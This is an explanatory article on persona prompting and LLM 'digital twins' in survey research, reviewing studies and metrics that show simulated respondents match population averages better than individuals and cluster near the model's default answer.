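# Persona prompting versus imitating a specific person: why short descriptions of different people produce similar outputs

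## Describing a person and imitating a person

Persona prompting means telling a language model, in a few words or lines before a question or writing task, whom to speak as. Survey researchers use it to simulate respondents, designers use it to simulate customers, and ordinary users use it to get text in another voice. Imitating a specific person often goes by the same name, but it is harder. The model has to produce what one real person would say or write, and someone has to check the result against what that person actually said or wrote.

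A researcher might give a model a survey question about climate change, with five possible answers from not at all worried to extremely worried, first after the line "You are a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio" and then after "You are a 30-year-old teacher from Texas". The two answers may be the same, and both will probably be sensible guesses about somebody. But each line fits many different people. One nurse may have bailed out a flooded basement twice, another may have a brother who works on an oil rig, and a third may never think about the weather. To predict a particular person's answer, the model would need information about that person that bears on the question, and the researcher would need the person's own answer, kept out of the prompt, to check the prediction.

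A persona description is any text in the prompt that specifies whom the model should answer or write as. It counts as short if it is a list of attributes or is at most about a paragraph long. Individual-specific imitation is the task of reproducing one real person, scored on that person's answers or texts that the model has not seen. The default answer is the one a model gives when the prompt contains no persona description.

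### How a prompt steers a model

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write this as P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎). The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A small change in the earlier text can reverse which of two words is more likely to come next. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is a likely next word after "Can you come" and "bananas" is an unlikely one, but "bananas" is more likely than "home" after "Can you eat".

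A persona description works in the same way. The nurse line adds seven words to the context, since the model has no separate input for a person. Its effect on the answer depends on what the model learned in training about the kind of text that follows such words.

Sampling means picking the next token at random in proportion to its probability, and temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens those probabilities first. The network produces a raw score u for each token. The software divides each score by the temperature τ, and a token's probability is then exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u/τ) over all tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, four candidate words have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The top word has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1 and 0.59 at 0.5. At 0.1 its probability is 0.95, so it comes out nearly every time. At 10 it is 0.27, close to an even split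 among the four. A higher temperature therefore makes repeated runs of one prompt differ more, but it adds no information about the nurse. Users also cannot always change the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5-series models do not accept a temperature setting, as Suchecki and Florès (2026) note in *Answering the persona, not the person*.

A base model has only learned to predict text, most of it from the web. It can continue a forum thread in the style of its posters, or a speech in the style of Barack Obama. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author with a large cast of characters. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines a single character, the Assistant,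 which users talk to by default. If they are right, a user who gives a commercial chatbot a persona prompt is asking one trained character to play another.

Besides describing the nurse, a user can paste examples of her writing into the prompt, such as twenty of her earlier survey answers or five of her emails. The model then continues the pattern without any change to its weights, the numbers that training sets. Jurafsky and Martin caution that examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format, and that even examples with wrong answers can improve results. This is a reason to doubt that a pasted sample automatically conveys what is distinctive about its author, although the finding concerns ordinary tasks rather than imitating people.

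Retrieval-augmented generation automates the choice of what to paste into the prompt by searching a collection for the passages that best match the question. Jurafsky and Martin mention personal email and medical records among the private collections where this is useful. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights by continuing its training on new text, which can come from one person or from thousands.

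### What people put in a persona description

The most common kind of description is a demographic list, which gives age, sex, job and place. A trait list gives personality or values instead. Other descriptions are paragraphs that real people wrote when asked to describe themselves. Invented characters have a name and some biography, but there is no real person to compare them with. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 papers and quotes several kinds of description, including "You are a conservative person", "I love to go to Disney World", and a table row with "Age: 73" and "Openness: Extremely High".

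Another of their examples is "Speak like Muhammad Ali". This prompt is as short as the rest, but a model has probably seen a great deal of text about Ali, so it can draw on far more information than the four words contain. There is no comparable body of text about the nurse. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing systems, accordingly separates well-known characters from demographic groups, and both from "individualized" personas, which developers build and update using a user's own data.

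Researchers also vary the wording of persona prompts. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed the prompts in 47 papers and found that some address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some use the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and some use an interview format in which the respondent states her gender. Some signal ethnicity with a label and others with a surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez". These choices affect the output, but none of them gives the model more information about any one woman.

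Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025), in *Using AI for User Representation*, collected 83 persona prompts from 27 articles and counted the attributes they described. The prompts ranged from 22 to 309 words, with a median of 66. Each article's prompts named 5.5 attributes on average, compared with 8.8 in an earlier study of persona templates drawn from user data. Of the 150 attribute mentions, 78 were demographic. Age was the most common attribute, with 16 mentions, followed by name with 12 and occupation and gender with 11 each. Political ideology and "dark secret" each appeared once.

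Those figures reflect what designers think a person's profile should contain more than what survey researchers give the model, because 22 of the 27 articles had the model write a persona and only 7 used personas to predict anything. But Batzner and colleagues found similar preferences in their own set of papers, where gender appeared in 25, age in 19 and race or ethnicity in 17. The description of the nurse from Ohio, which gives her age, job and state, is typical but slightly short on detail.

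Suchecki and Florès used a prompt at the long end of the list format, with 31 attributes all taken from one real respondent to the European Social Survey. Their printed example is a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town, with 14 years of education and three people in her household, who is coping on her present income. Another 21 lines describe how much she cares about things such as adventure, tradition and being rich. They built 14,000 such profiles and put 15 attitude questions to two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the actual respondent. Model error does not explain all of that gap. The real respondents' own answers correlated only 0.44 with the profile average, so even a model that predicted that average exactly would have missed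 much of what each person answered.

### A character, a population or a copy

A game designer who writes a persona prompt usually wants a believable character, which succeeds if people find it plausible and consistent. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) describes the "generative agents" of 2023 as an early case. These were software characters in a simulated world, with names, ages and personality traits in their prompts. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) distinguishes being human-like from being faithful to a target person, and points out that a wholly fictional persona, which has no real person to match, can pass a test of human-likeness.

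A pollster wants the simulated answers to each question to match a real population's in their average, their spread and the share of respondents at each point on the scale. It does not matter which simulated respondent gives which answer, as long as the totals and the comparisons between groups are accurate.

Copying one person faithfully is a stricter standard than reproducing a population, because the predictions have to match that person. Suppose the model predicts "very worried" for the nurse and "not very worried" for the teacher, and the truth is the other way round. The average and the spread are exactly right, but both predictions are wrong. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) points out that shuffling a model's predictions for one question among the participants preserves the average and the distribution but removes the match to individuals. A simulated population can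 therefore be realistic without containing a good copy of anyone, although perfect copies of a representative sample would add up to a realistic population.

Most studies have tested whether simulated answers match those of a population, rather than those of each individual. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers. By their criteria, 35 checked only averages and another 11 checked distributions. Six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, but none of the six reported how accurate it would be to predict the item mean (the average human answer to the question) for everybody, which is a hard baseline to beat.

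### Answers and prose

The model should reproduce a person's answers, which are choices from a fixed list. Researchers can score these answers with simple arithmetic, and can ask the same person the same questions some weeks later to learn how consistent people are. Suchecki and Florès's prompts required the model to return only the chosen option, so style played no part.

Prose is harder to score because a person could write the same email in many ways, so there is no single right text to compare with. A judge also has to separate the writer's style from the topic. A model could get all the nurse's opinions right in sentences she would never write, or copy her clipped openings and stray commas but get her opinions wrong.

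Lutz and colleagues studied both targets, though for groups rather than individuals, and needed a separate measure for each. For survey answers, they computed the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real group's. For self-descriptions, they generated 100 texts per prompt and measured how much the texts differed in meaning and which words distinguished one group's texts from another's. They wanted groups to differ in their survey answers, because real groups do, but treated differences by race and gender in the self-descriptions as a warning sign, since there is little evidence that real people's self-descriptions can be told apart by race and gender alone.

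### Silicon samples

Much of the current work on simulated respondents goes back to a paper by Argyle and colleagues (preprint 2022; *Political Analysis*, 2023). For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, they used the participant's recorded answers to write a short first-person backstory, including details such as race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then gave the backstory to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and measured the probability it assigned to each candidate's name after the words "In 2016, I voted for".

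The researchers called their method silicon sampling. The overall probability of a vote V is the sum, over all backstories B, of P(V | B) × P(B). A model trained on internet text has the wrong P(B), because people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. So the researchers took the backstories from a representative survey and used the model only to estimate P(V | B).

The results for the whole sample were close. In GPT-3's output, Mitt Romney's share of the 2012 vote was 39.1 percent, compared with 40.4 percent among the survey's participants. Donald Trump's share was too low in 2016, at 43.2 percent compared with 47.7, and too high in 2020, at 47.2 percent compared with 41.2. The paper's central idea is that the right context can bring out the response patterns of a group, but the paper states that this "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual".

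It does report that GPT-3 matched individual participants' votes 85 to 89 percent of the time across the three elections, but the backstories included party and ideology. Agreement was 97 percent for strong partisans, whose votes are easy to predict from their party, and between 53 and 62 percent for pure independents, which is not much better than chance. Ahn and colleagues later scored GPT-3's released predictions for four attitude questions from the same survey, person by person. On a scale where 100 is exact agreement, GPT-3 scored 75.3, slightly below the 76.6 obtained by predicting the average answer of the other participants.

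Even for groups, the method remains unreliable with newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two versions of it with GPT-5.4, and both diverged meaningfully from the human samples. One difficulty is that the usual procedure treats each call to the model as one draw from the answers that people fitting the description would give. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a post-trained model that gave the same answer in all 200 calls, although when asked for the split it correctly answered 70 to 30.

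Researchers have applied the technique to individuals as well as groups. Some have built digital twins, which are models given one real person's data so that they can answer in that person's place, using about 500 survey answers per person. Others have simulated about a thousand people from two-hour interviews. A close match to the national vote share does not test whether these models answer as the individuals would.

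## What it means for outputs to be alike, and how to measure it

People who complain that simulated respondents all sound the same can mean different things. The answers may be closer together than real people's answers are. They may be close to what the model says by default. Or they may vary as much as real answers but be unrelated to the people they are meant to simulate, so that a nurse's simulated twin is no more like her than a stranger's twin is. A model can have one of these faults without the others, so researchers need different measurements to detect them. Survey answers are the easiest to start with, because an answer on a fixed scale is already a number.

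### Three properties

Ahn and colleagues judge simulated answers by three standards. The answers match the item mean if their average for a question equals the average human answer. They match the distribution if they also have the same spread and shape as the human answers. They match individuals if each person's predicted deviation from the item mean equals that person's real deviation.

Shuffling a question's predictions among the participants destroys only the match to individuals, including in experiments. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that simulated answers could reproduce both the human distribution and the effect of a treatment even after being randomly reassigned across people. A score that stays the same after a shuffle therefore provides no evidence about individuals.

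An example with three people shows how predictions can do well on one property and poorly on another. The three people answer 20, 50 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows scores for four sets of predictions of their answers. Accuracy is 100 minus the mean absolute error, and the spread ratio is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers.

| Predictions | Mean | Spread ratio | Correlation across people | Accuracy |
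|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0 | undefined | 80.0 |
| 80, 50, 20 | 50 | 1 | −1 | 60.0 |
| 40, 50, 60 | 50 | 0.33 | 1 | 86.7 |
| 40, 70, 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 80.0 |

Predicting 50 for everyone produces errors of 30, 0 and 30, so it scores 80 without distinguishing anybody. The predictions 80, 50 and 20 match the mean and spread of the real answers (20, 50 and 80), but they swap the answers of the first and last person and score only 60. Assigning the three real answers at random would score 73.3 on average. A model that cannot tell people apart therefore gets a higher accuracy by predicting the middle for everyone than by producing realistic variety.

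The predictions 40, 50 and 60 score highest, although their spread is only a third of the spread in the human answers. The last set is 20 points too high throughout and ties with the constant prediction, but the constant prediction is the more serious failure. Anyone who learned the true mean could correct the last set by subtracting 20, while no such correction can turn 50, 50 and 50 into three different people. Wang and colleagues note that, in practice, a small sample of real answers is enough to correct a shared bias but cannot supply the information about individuals that the predictions lack.

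*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) and *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) both report an accuracy score, a correlation across participants for each question, and a comparison of the spread of the twins' answers with the spread of the human answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann explain that accuracy cannot show whether twins rank people correctly if the twins' answers are close to the human mean on every question.

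### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn and colleagues also ask what a person's deviation consists of. They first convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 100. An answer x on a scale from a to b becomes 100 × (x − a)/(b − a), so a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 75.

Ahn and colleagues then split the answer into the item mean, what they call the stable signal, and noise. Suppose the item mean on a question about climate worry is 55 and the nurse answers 80, a deviation of +25. If the researchers ask her again a month later, she may say 70. The stable signal is the part of her deviation that repeats across her answers and reflects a settled difference between her and other people. Noise is the part that changes from day to day.

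The last step divides the stable signal. Some people answer most questions a little higher than others do, whatever the question is about, and the stable part of that general tendency is the person signal. The person-by-item signal is what remains: the stable part of the deviation on this particular question, beyond the person's general tendency. The flooded basement from the earlier example would belong here, because it could raise the nurse's worry about the climate without changing her answers about diet or trust in the courts. With invented numbers, her first answer could break down like this:

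80 = 55 (item mean) + 3 (person signal) + 15 (person-by-item signal) + 7 (noise)

A statistical model can estimate how much each of these parts contributes to the variance if thousands of people answer many questions on two occasions. The parts can't be calculated from one answer, or reliably from one person. Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia and colleagues published in 2025, provides the data needed for such a model. Its 2,058 American participants answered more than 500 questions in four waves, and the last wave repeated 88 earlier questions. Ahn and colleagues used 49 repeated questions with ordered, bounded scales, which participants had answered twice, a median of about four weeks apart.

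After the item means were removed, 61.2 percent of the variance was stable and 38.8 percent was noise. The stable part consisted of 54.8 points of person-by-item signal, which is how people differed on particular questions, and 6.4 points of person signal, which is how they differed in general. The first was about 8.5 times as large as the second. This limits how much a short description can help, because a line about someone's age, job or temperament can indicate how they tend to answer in general, but it helps with a particular question only if it is relevant to that question.

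The 61.2 percent is also the upper limit on the squared correlation between predicted and real deviations. A predictor that got every stable deviation right would still miss the noise, which is assumed to be unrelated to anything in the persona. Its squared correlation with the real deviations would therefore equal the stable share of their variance, 0.612. The correlation between people's two answers, after subtracting each occasion's item means, is also 0.612. This correlation equals the stable share without being squared because both answers contain noise and they share only the stable variance.

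### A score for deviations

To score a model on this basis, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both the real answer and the prediction, then correlate the two sets of deviations across all pairs of persons and items. Let z be person p's answer to item i, ẑ the prediction and z̄ the human mean for the item:

d(p,i) = z(p,i) − z̄(i)

d̂(p,i) = ẑ(p,i) − z̄(i)

de-meaned R² = [Corr(d, d̂)]²

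A constant prediction of the item mean has no deviations, so it cannot gain anything on this score. But squaring removes the sign, so the reversed predictions 80, 50 and 20 score a perfect 1, just as exact predictions would. The predictions 40, 50 and 60 also score 1, because a correlation does not depend on the size of the deviations. A reader therefore also needs the direction of the association and the spread ratio.

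The score also depends somewhat on which mean is subtracted. If a model is 10 points too high on one question and 10 too low on another, these offsets remain in its deviations and usually weaken the correlation. Subtracting the model's own item means from its predictions removes them. This raises the score from 4.44 to 5.70 percent in Ahn and colleagues' main analysis of data from Peng and colleagues' mega-study, a set of 19 new studies with matched digital twins.

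### Correlations across questions and across people

A study can report a high correlation between a model's responses and a person's without showing that the model has any information about that person, depending on what the researchers correlate.

Suppose people rate their support for three proposals, and the average ratings are 10, 50 and 90. One person answers 20, 40 and 100, and another answers 0, 60 and 80, so they deviate from the average in opposite directions on every proposal. A model that predicts 10, 50 and 90 for both of them still correlates 0.96 with each person's answers, because it correctly predicts which proposals get high ratings and which get low ones. But for any single proposal, the model predicts the same rating for both people, so the correlation across people is undefined.

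In the mega-study data, the correlation between predictions and answers depends on whether it is computed across questions or across people. For each of 1,567 participants, Ahn and colleagues correlated the model's predictions with that participant's answers across questions, and the average was 0.350. When they replaced the predictions with the average answers of all the other participants, the correlation rose to 0.415. The average correlation across people on a single question in the mega-study was only about 0.2. A paper that reported only the 0.350 could easily give the impression that its twins captured individual differences.

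Experiments have a further complication, because participants in different conditions see different versions of a task. If one version draws higher answers from humans and from twins, the two sets of answers will correlate across people even if the twins contain no information about anyone. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the average of each condition T before correlating:

ρ = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T])

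They applied this to 12 contrasts from Twin-2K-500, using the predictions released with the dataset. In a framing task, which tests whether the wording of a choice changes people's decisions, the human effect was 0.761 standard deviations and the twins' effect was 0.941. This is a successful replication by the usual standard, but the correlation within conditions was 0.003, so the twins' answers gave practically no indication of who would answer higher or lower than others in the same condition. The median correlation across the 12 contrasts was 0.028.

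The opposite also happened, on a task called proportion dominance. The correlation was 0.260, the highest of the 12, but the human effect was 0.224 and the twins' effect was −0.040. The twins' answers partly predicted who would answer high or low, but their overall effect was in the wrong direction.

### What models get right and what they miss

Ahn and colleagues compared released predictions in four datasets with an item-mean baseline, which predicts each participant's answer from the average answer of other participants and uses no information about the person. They split the participants into five groups and calculated each group's baseline from the other four, so the baseline never used a participant's own answer to predict it.

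| Dataset | Model | Model accuracy | Baseline accuracy | De-meaned R² | Median spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% | 0.49 |
| American National Election Studies | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% | 0.99 |

SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments, and the scores here come from 40 that the model had not seen in training. The accuracy measures differ somewhat between datasets, so the meaningful comparison is between the model and the baseline in the same row. The baseline scores higher than the model in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

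Comparison with the item-mean baseline makes some earlier results look less impressive. On the accuracy measure for Twin-2K-500, participants reproduced their own earlier answers with a score of 81.6. The model reached 89 percent of that score, while the item-mean baseline, which uses no information about the individual participant, reached 92.6 percent.

The models do use some information about the person, but the association is small. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each mega-study participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, the de-meaned R² fell from 4.44 percent to at most 0.036 percent across 10,000 attempts. The models' age does not seem to be the main problem, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.2 and 2.8 percent in the same mega-study with the same full persona.

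One objection is that the baseline has an unfair advantage, because it needs human answers to the same question the model is given. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) left such baselines out of its evaluation for this reason. The objection is fair in practice, since a company with a new question has no item mean to use, and a model's guess may well be worth having. But this defends the model as a predictor of averages. If someone says that a twin reproduces an individual, it is reasonable to check whether the twin does better than giving everyone the same answer, and the evaluator already has the data to do so.

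A newer test supports the baseline result and also shows why it needs careful reading. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", including a version of GPT-6 Luna. Decision models are a new type of language model that returns a probability for each point on a scale instead of text. Each model received 11 facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees and forecast that person's answers to 68 questions about work. On a score that gives partial credit for forecasts near the real answer, all 14 models did 6 to 55 percent worse than a forecast based on how often other respondents gave each answer.

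Most of the loss to the baseline came from getting the average wrong. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave every respondent the same forecast, the model's own average, it was already 7 to 51 percent worse than the human frequencies. The models ranked people on each question about as well as a regression on the same 11 facts, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.19 for the models and 0.15 for the regression. The regression improved on the human frequencies by only 1 percent. Losing to the baseline can therefore reflect a biased average, a lack of information about individuals, or both, and a researcher has to score the deviations from the average separately to find out which.

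Too little spread is a separate failure from getting individuals' answers wrong. In three of the four datasets in the table, the model's answers to the typical question were only about half to two thirds as spread out as the human ones. GPT-3's spread nearly matched the human spread, with a ratio of 0.99, but that figure rests on four questions, and GPT-3 still predicted individuals' answers less accurately than the item mean did.

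Widening the spread of the model's answers would not fully correct their distributions either. Ahn and colleagues compressed the human answers in the mega-study to match the model's mean and spread, then measured the skewness, or lopsidedness, of each distribution. The skewness of the compressed answers still correlated 0.754 with that of the original human answers. The skewness of the model's answers correlated only 0.397 with it, so the model's distributions had the wrong shape as well as the wrong width. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, ran a similar check on a Korean experiment about buying instant noodles. For the number of packets bought, no model came closer to the human distributions than a baseline that used the pooled human distribution for every experimental condition. Some models that matched the human averages well were further off than this baseline.

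### Why policy questions are different

The overall score gives little information about where a model succeeds, so Ahn and colleagues estimate how much of each type of signal the predictions recover. They isolate the question-specific part of the human answers and of the predictions, then calculate the covariance between the two parts. The recovered amount is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the predictions' part, expressed as a share of the total human variance around the item means. A negative covariance counts as zero, so reversed predictions get no credit.

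In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered about 10 percent of the person-by-item signal and 32 percent of the much smaller person signal. Each participant's own answer from the earlier wave recovered 58 percent of the person-by-item signal, which is about as much as a single answer can recover given its noise. The model had no access to these earlier answers, so the 58 percent is a reference for how much is predictable and shouldn't be read as a like-for-like comparison.

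The estimated recovery for the mega-study was 9 percent, assuming that 61.2 percent of the variance was stable. Ahn and colleagues borrowed that share from Twin-2K-500 because mega-study participants answered each question only once. If only 30 percent of the variance were stable, the same predictions would have recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal.

The 10 percent average in Twin-2K-500 also combines very different results from different kinds of questions. Participants said how much they supported each of ten policies and estimated what share of the public supported each one. Of the other 29 questions, 21 came from experiments in which each participant saw only one version. The table gives the person-by-item signal in each set and the amounts recovered, in percentage points of that set's variance around the item means.

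| Questions | Person-by-item signal | Recovered by the model | Recovered by the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimated public support for them | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| 29 other questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The model recovered roughly a quarter of the consistent differences between people in their own policy views. On the 29 other questions it recovered less than a hundredth, although people differed almost as consistently. This fits Wang and colleagues' near-zero correlations, which come from the same twins and from experimental tasks such as framing and anchoring. Similarly, in the election data, GPT-3's predictions explained 21 percent of the variation between people in ideology and 19 percent in party identification, but 0.05 percent in patriotism.

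A plausible explanation is that someone's age, religion and other opinions help predict their view of a tax or a gun law, and models are trained on a great deal of text in which these things occur together. A survey record contains very little that helps predict how a person reacts to a particular wording of a gamble. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the persona lacks the relevant information or the model fails to use it. There is some evidence that models leave information unused, since a regression trained on other participants' answers and given the same records predicted two to three times as much of the deviations as the models did.

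A good result on political questions does not show that simulated respondents will do well on other topics. Political surveys are among the most popular tests of simulated respondents, and they may be close to the best case.

### What different studies need

Many uses do not require the model to imitate a specific person. A study that estimates average support for a proposal needs only the item mean. A first comparison of which of two slogans people prefer needs only the difference between the averages to be right. Suchecki and Florès found that their models followed the typical answer for a profile much better than the actual respondent's answer, but they still consider synthetic respondents suitable for exploring the direction of an effect, pretesting questionnaires and comparing broad segments of a population.

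Even then, someone should check the averages. In the mega-study, the model's mean answers to 133 questions correlated 0.774 with the human means, which is good for ranking questions by how high people answer. But the model's means were off by an average of 8.6 points on the 100-point scale. That error is too large for an election forecast but may be acceptable for choosing which five of 20 product ideas to test on real customers.

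Studies of polarization, inequality of opinion or the size of a minority also need the distribution. A less obvious case is power analysis, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) mention in *Plausible but Not Valid*. Researchers use it to work out how many participants they need to detect an effect. If the model gets the difference between two groups right but its answers have half the spread of human answers, the effect looks twice as large relative to the variation between people, and the researchers would recruit about a quarter of the participants they need.

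Simulated answers can match the human distribution on every question and still misrepresent how the answers relate to each other. Shuffling the answers to each question separately, for example, keeps every distribution intact but removes any link between trust in doctors and willingness to be vaccinated. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends testing these relationships directly and treating a structure cleaner than the human one as a failure. Simulated people's answers are more consistent with one another than real people's. In *Probable but Not Valid*, the average correlation between two questions was 0.22 among the human respondents and 0.36 for the median of 47 text-generating models. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the real answers to 15 attitude questions varied along nearly ten effective dimensions and the models'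 answers along about five.

A digital twin must match its individual owner if it is used to fill in missing answers or predict what the owner would choose. Less obviously, the match is also needed when twins are used to reduce the number of human respondents, even if the goal is only a population average. Some statistical methods combine a small human sample with many predictions and correct the model's bias. Wang and colleagues show that, however many predictions are available, these methods can reduce the variance of an estimated mean by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between predictions and answers across people. For their 12 contrasts, this calculation gives a reduction of at most 6.7 percent, equivalent to recruiting about 7 percent more people, and less than 1 percent for ten of them.

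## Survey answers from personas and the model's default answer

A persona helps a model imitate someone only if it moves the model's answers away from its default and towards that person's. Checking this takes three answers to each question: the person's, the model's with the persona, and the model's without it. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a mega-study run mostly from Columbia University, is the largest study to collect all three.

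### How the mega-study worked

The 23 co-authors designed 19 studies on subjects that interested them, including hiring algorithms, misinformation, online privacy, luxury goods and political donations. They pre-registered (put on record beforehand) their plans for all 19 and named 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone is to share an article or apply for a job. They then invited the people whose records make up Twin-2K-500 to take part. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of them did, many in several studies, for 13,506 participations in total.

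For each participant, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a prompt containing that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, which had taken people almost two and a half hours on average. The text is about 128,000 characters long. More than half of the questions come from personality tests. The rest cover cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on bias, and whether the person would buy certain products at a given price. Only 14 are demographic. The prompt told the model to answer as this person, to stay consistent with the earlier answers, and to allow for human biases and cognitive limitations. When participants saw different versions of a question, the model got the version shown to the person it was imitating.

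The researchers also put the questions to GPT-4.1 with only the 14 demographic answers, which is close to a typical short persona description, and with no personal information. In the second condition, the prompt had the placeholder "[Empty Persona Profile]" in place of the record. The researchers still asked for the answers of a person with human limitations, so this default represents an unspecified survey participant and may differ from the model's answers as a chatbot.

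| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1, no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1, 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1, full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is the same measure as before, but on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 gets most of its improvement over random answers without knowing anything about the person. The full-record twins are 0.119 more accurate than random answers, and the default answer alone is 0.105 more accurate than random answers. The 14 demographic answers add 0.012, and the other 500 or so answers add 0.002, which is too little to distinguish from chance. On a scale from 1 to 7, the default answer is off by about 1.6 points on average and the full-record twin by about 1.5. In Ahn and colleagues' later analysis of the same data, the item-mean baseline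 was slightly more accurate than the full-record twins.

The full record helps more with telling people apart, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. That is still low, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between people's height and intelligence.

The default answer correlates with people's answers only because, for half of the outcomes, different participants saw different versions of the question. This variation probably also contributes to the 0.197, so the part that reflects knowledge of individuals is likely somewhat smaller.

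The twins' average answers were also not especially accurate. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 human standard deviations on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers estimate that the twins' average is about as accurate as the average from a survey of ten people.

### Closer to the default than to the person

The researchers found that a full-record twin's answer was, on average, 0.175 of the scale away from the default answer and 0.252 away from the answer of the person it was supposed to represent. It was closest, at 0.132, to the answer GPT-4.1 gave when it had only the 14 demographic facts. A twin given 500 of the Ohio nurse's answers would therefore typically answer more like a generic woman of her age and background than like her. Its answers would usually be closer even to the default answers than to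 hers.

This result is a little less damning than it sounds, because a cautious predictor can fail the distance test while making good use of the little it knows. In the earlier example, three people answered 20, 50 and 80, and the most accurate predictions were 40, 50 and 60. If the default answer is 50, those predictions are on average 6.7 points from the default and 13.3 points from the people.

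Still, a person's own second attempt would probably pass the test comfortably. When Twin-2K-500 participants answered some of their questions again, their new answers were about 0.18 of the scale away from their old ones. The default answer in the mega-study was about 0.27 away from people's answers, although the questions were different. The twins did not pass comfortably, which shows that this model, given this record, stayed close to its default answer.

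### How little the answers vary

The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant for 140 of them. In some cases the twins hardly varied. When a study about redistribution asked how much schooling participants' fathers had, almost all the twins reported that their father had only finished high school. In a study about sharing news headlines, many people chose the low end of a six-point scale because they would not share the headline, while the twins' answers clustered around the midpoint.

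Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, found the same lack of variety in attitudes to health care. They used summaries of 500 people from Twin-2K-500 to create digital twins with ChatGPT-4, and had the twins fill in a ten-item questionnaire about distrust of the health care system. They compared the answers with those of 400 jurors in Philadelphia from a 2004 paper. On every item, the twins' standard deviation was between 27 and 76 percent of the jurors'.

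Wu and colleagues describe the twins' answers as clustering around the center and avoiding extreme options. Their figures suggest that the answers do cluster, but around different points for different questions. The twins' averages ranged from 1.42 to 4.06 on the five-point scale. The 1.42 average, for an item about receiving high-quality care, is possible only if well over half of the twins picked the most trusting option. On whether medical records are kept private, the twins' average was 1.90 with a standard deviation of 0.32, which implies that at least 88 percent of them gave the same answer. The jurors' standard deviation on that item was 1.18.

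The jurors are a weak comparison group because they are not the people the twins represent, and they answered more than twenty years ago in a single city. That could easily explain some of the differences in the averages, but it's much harder to see how it could explain near-unanimity among 500 supposedly different Americans. The Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports the same problem in synthetic survey samples, which tend to portray some responses as nearly universal.

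Factual questions can produce even more uniform answers. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave six models an anchoring task about the number of African countries. In such tasks, people's estimates usually drift towards a figure they have just seen. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, for 99.95 percent of its twins, and Gemma 4 did so for 99.3 percent. To match human answers, a persona would have to make the model answer as if it knew less, which almost never happened with these two models.

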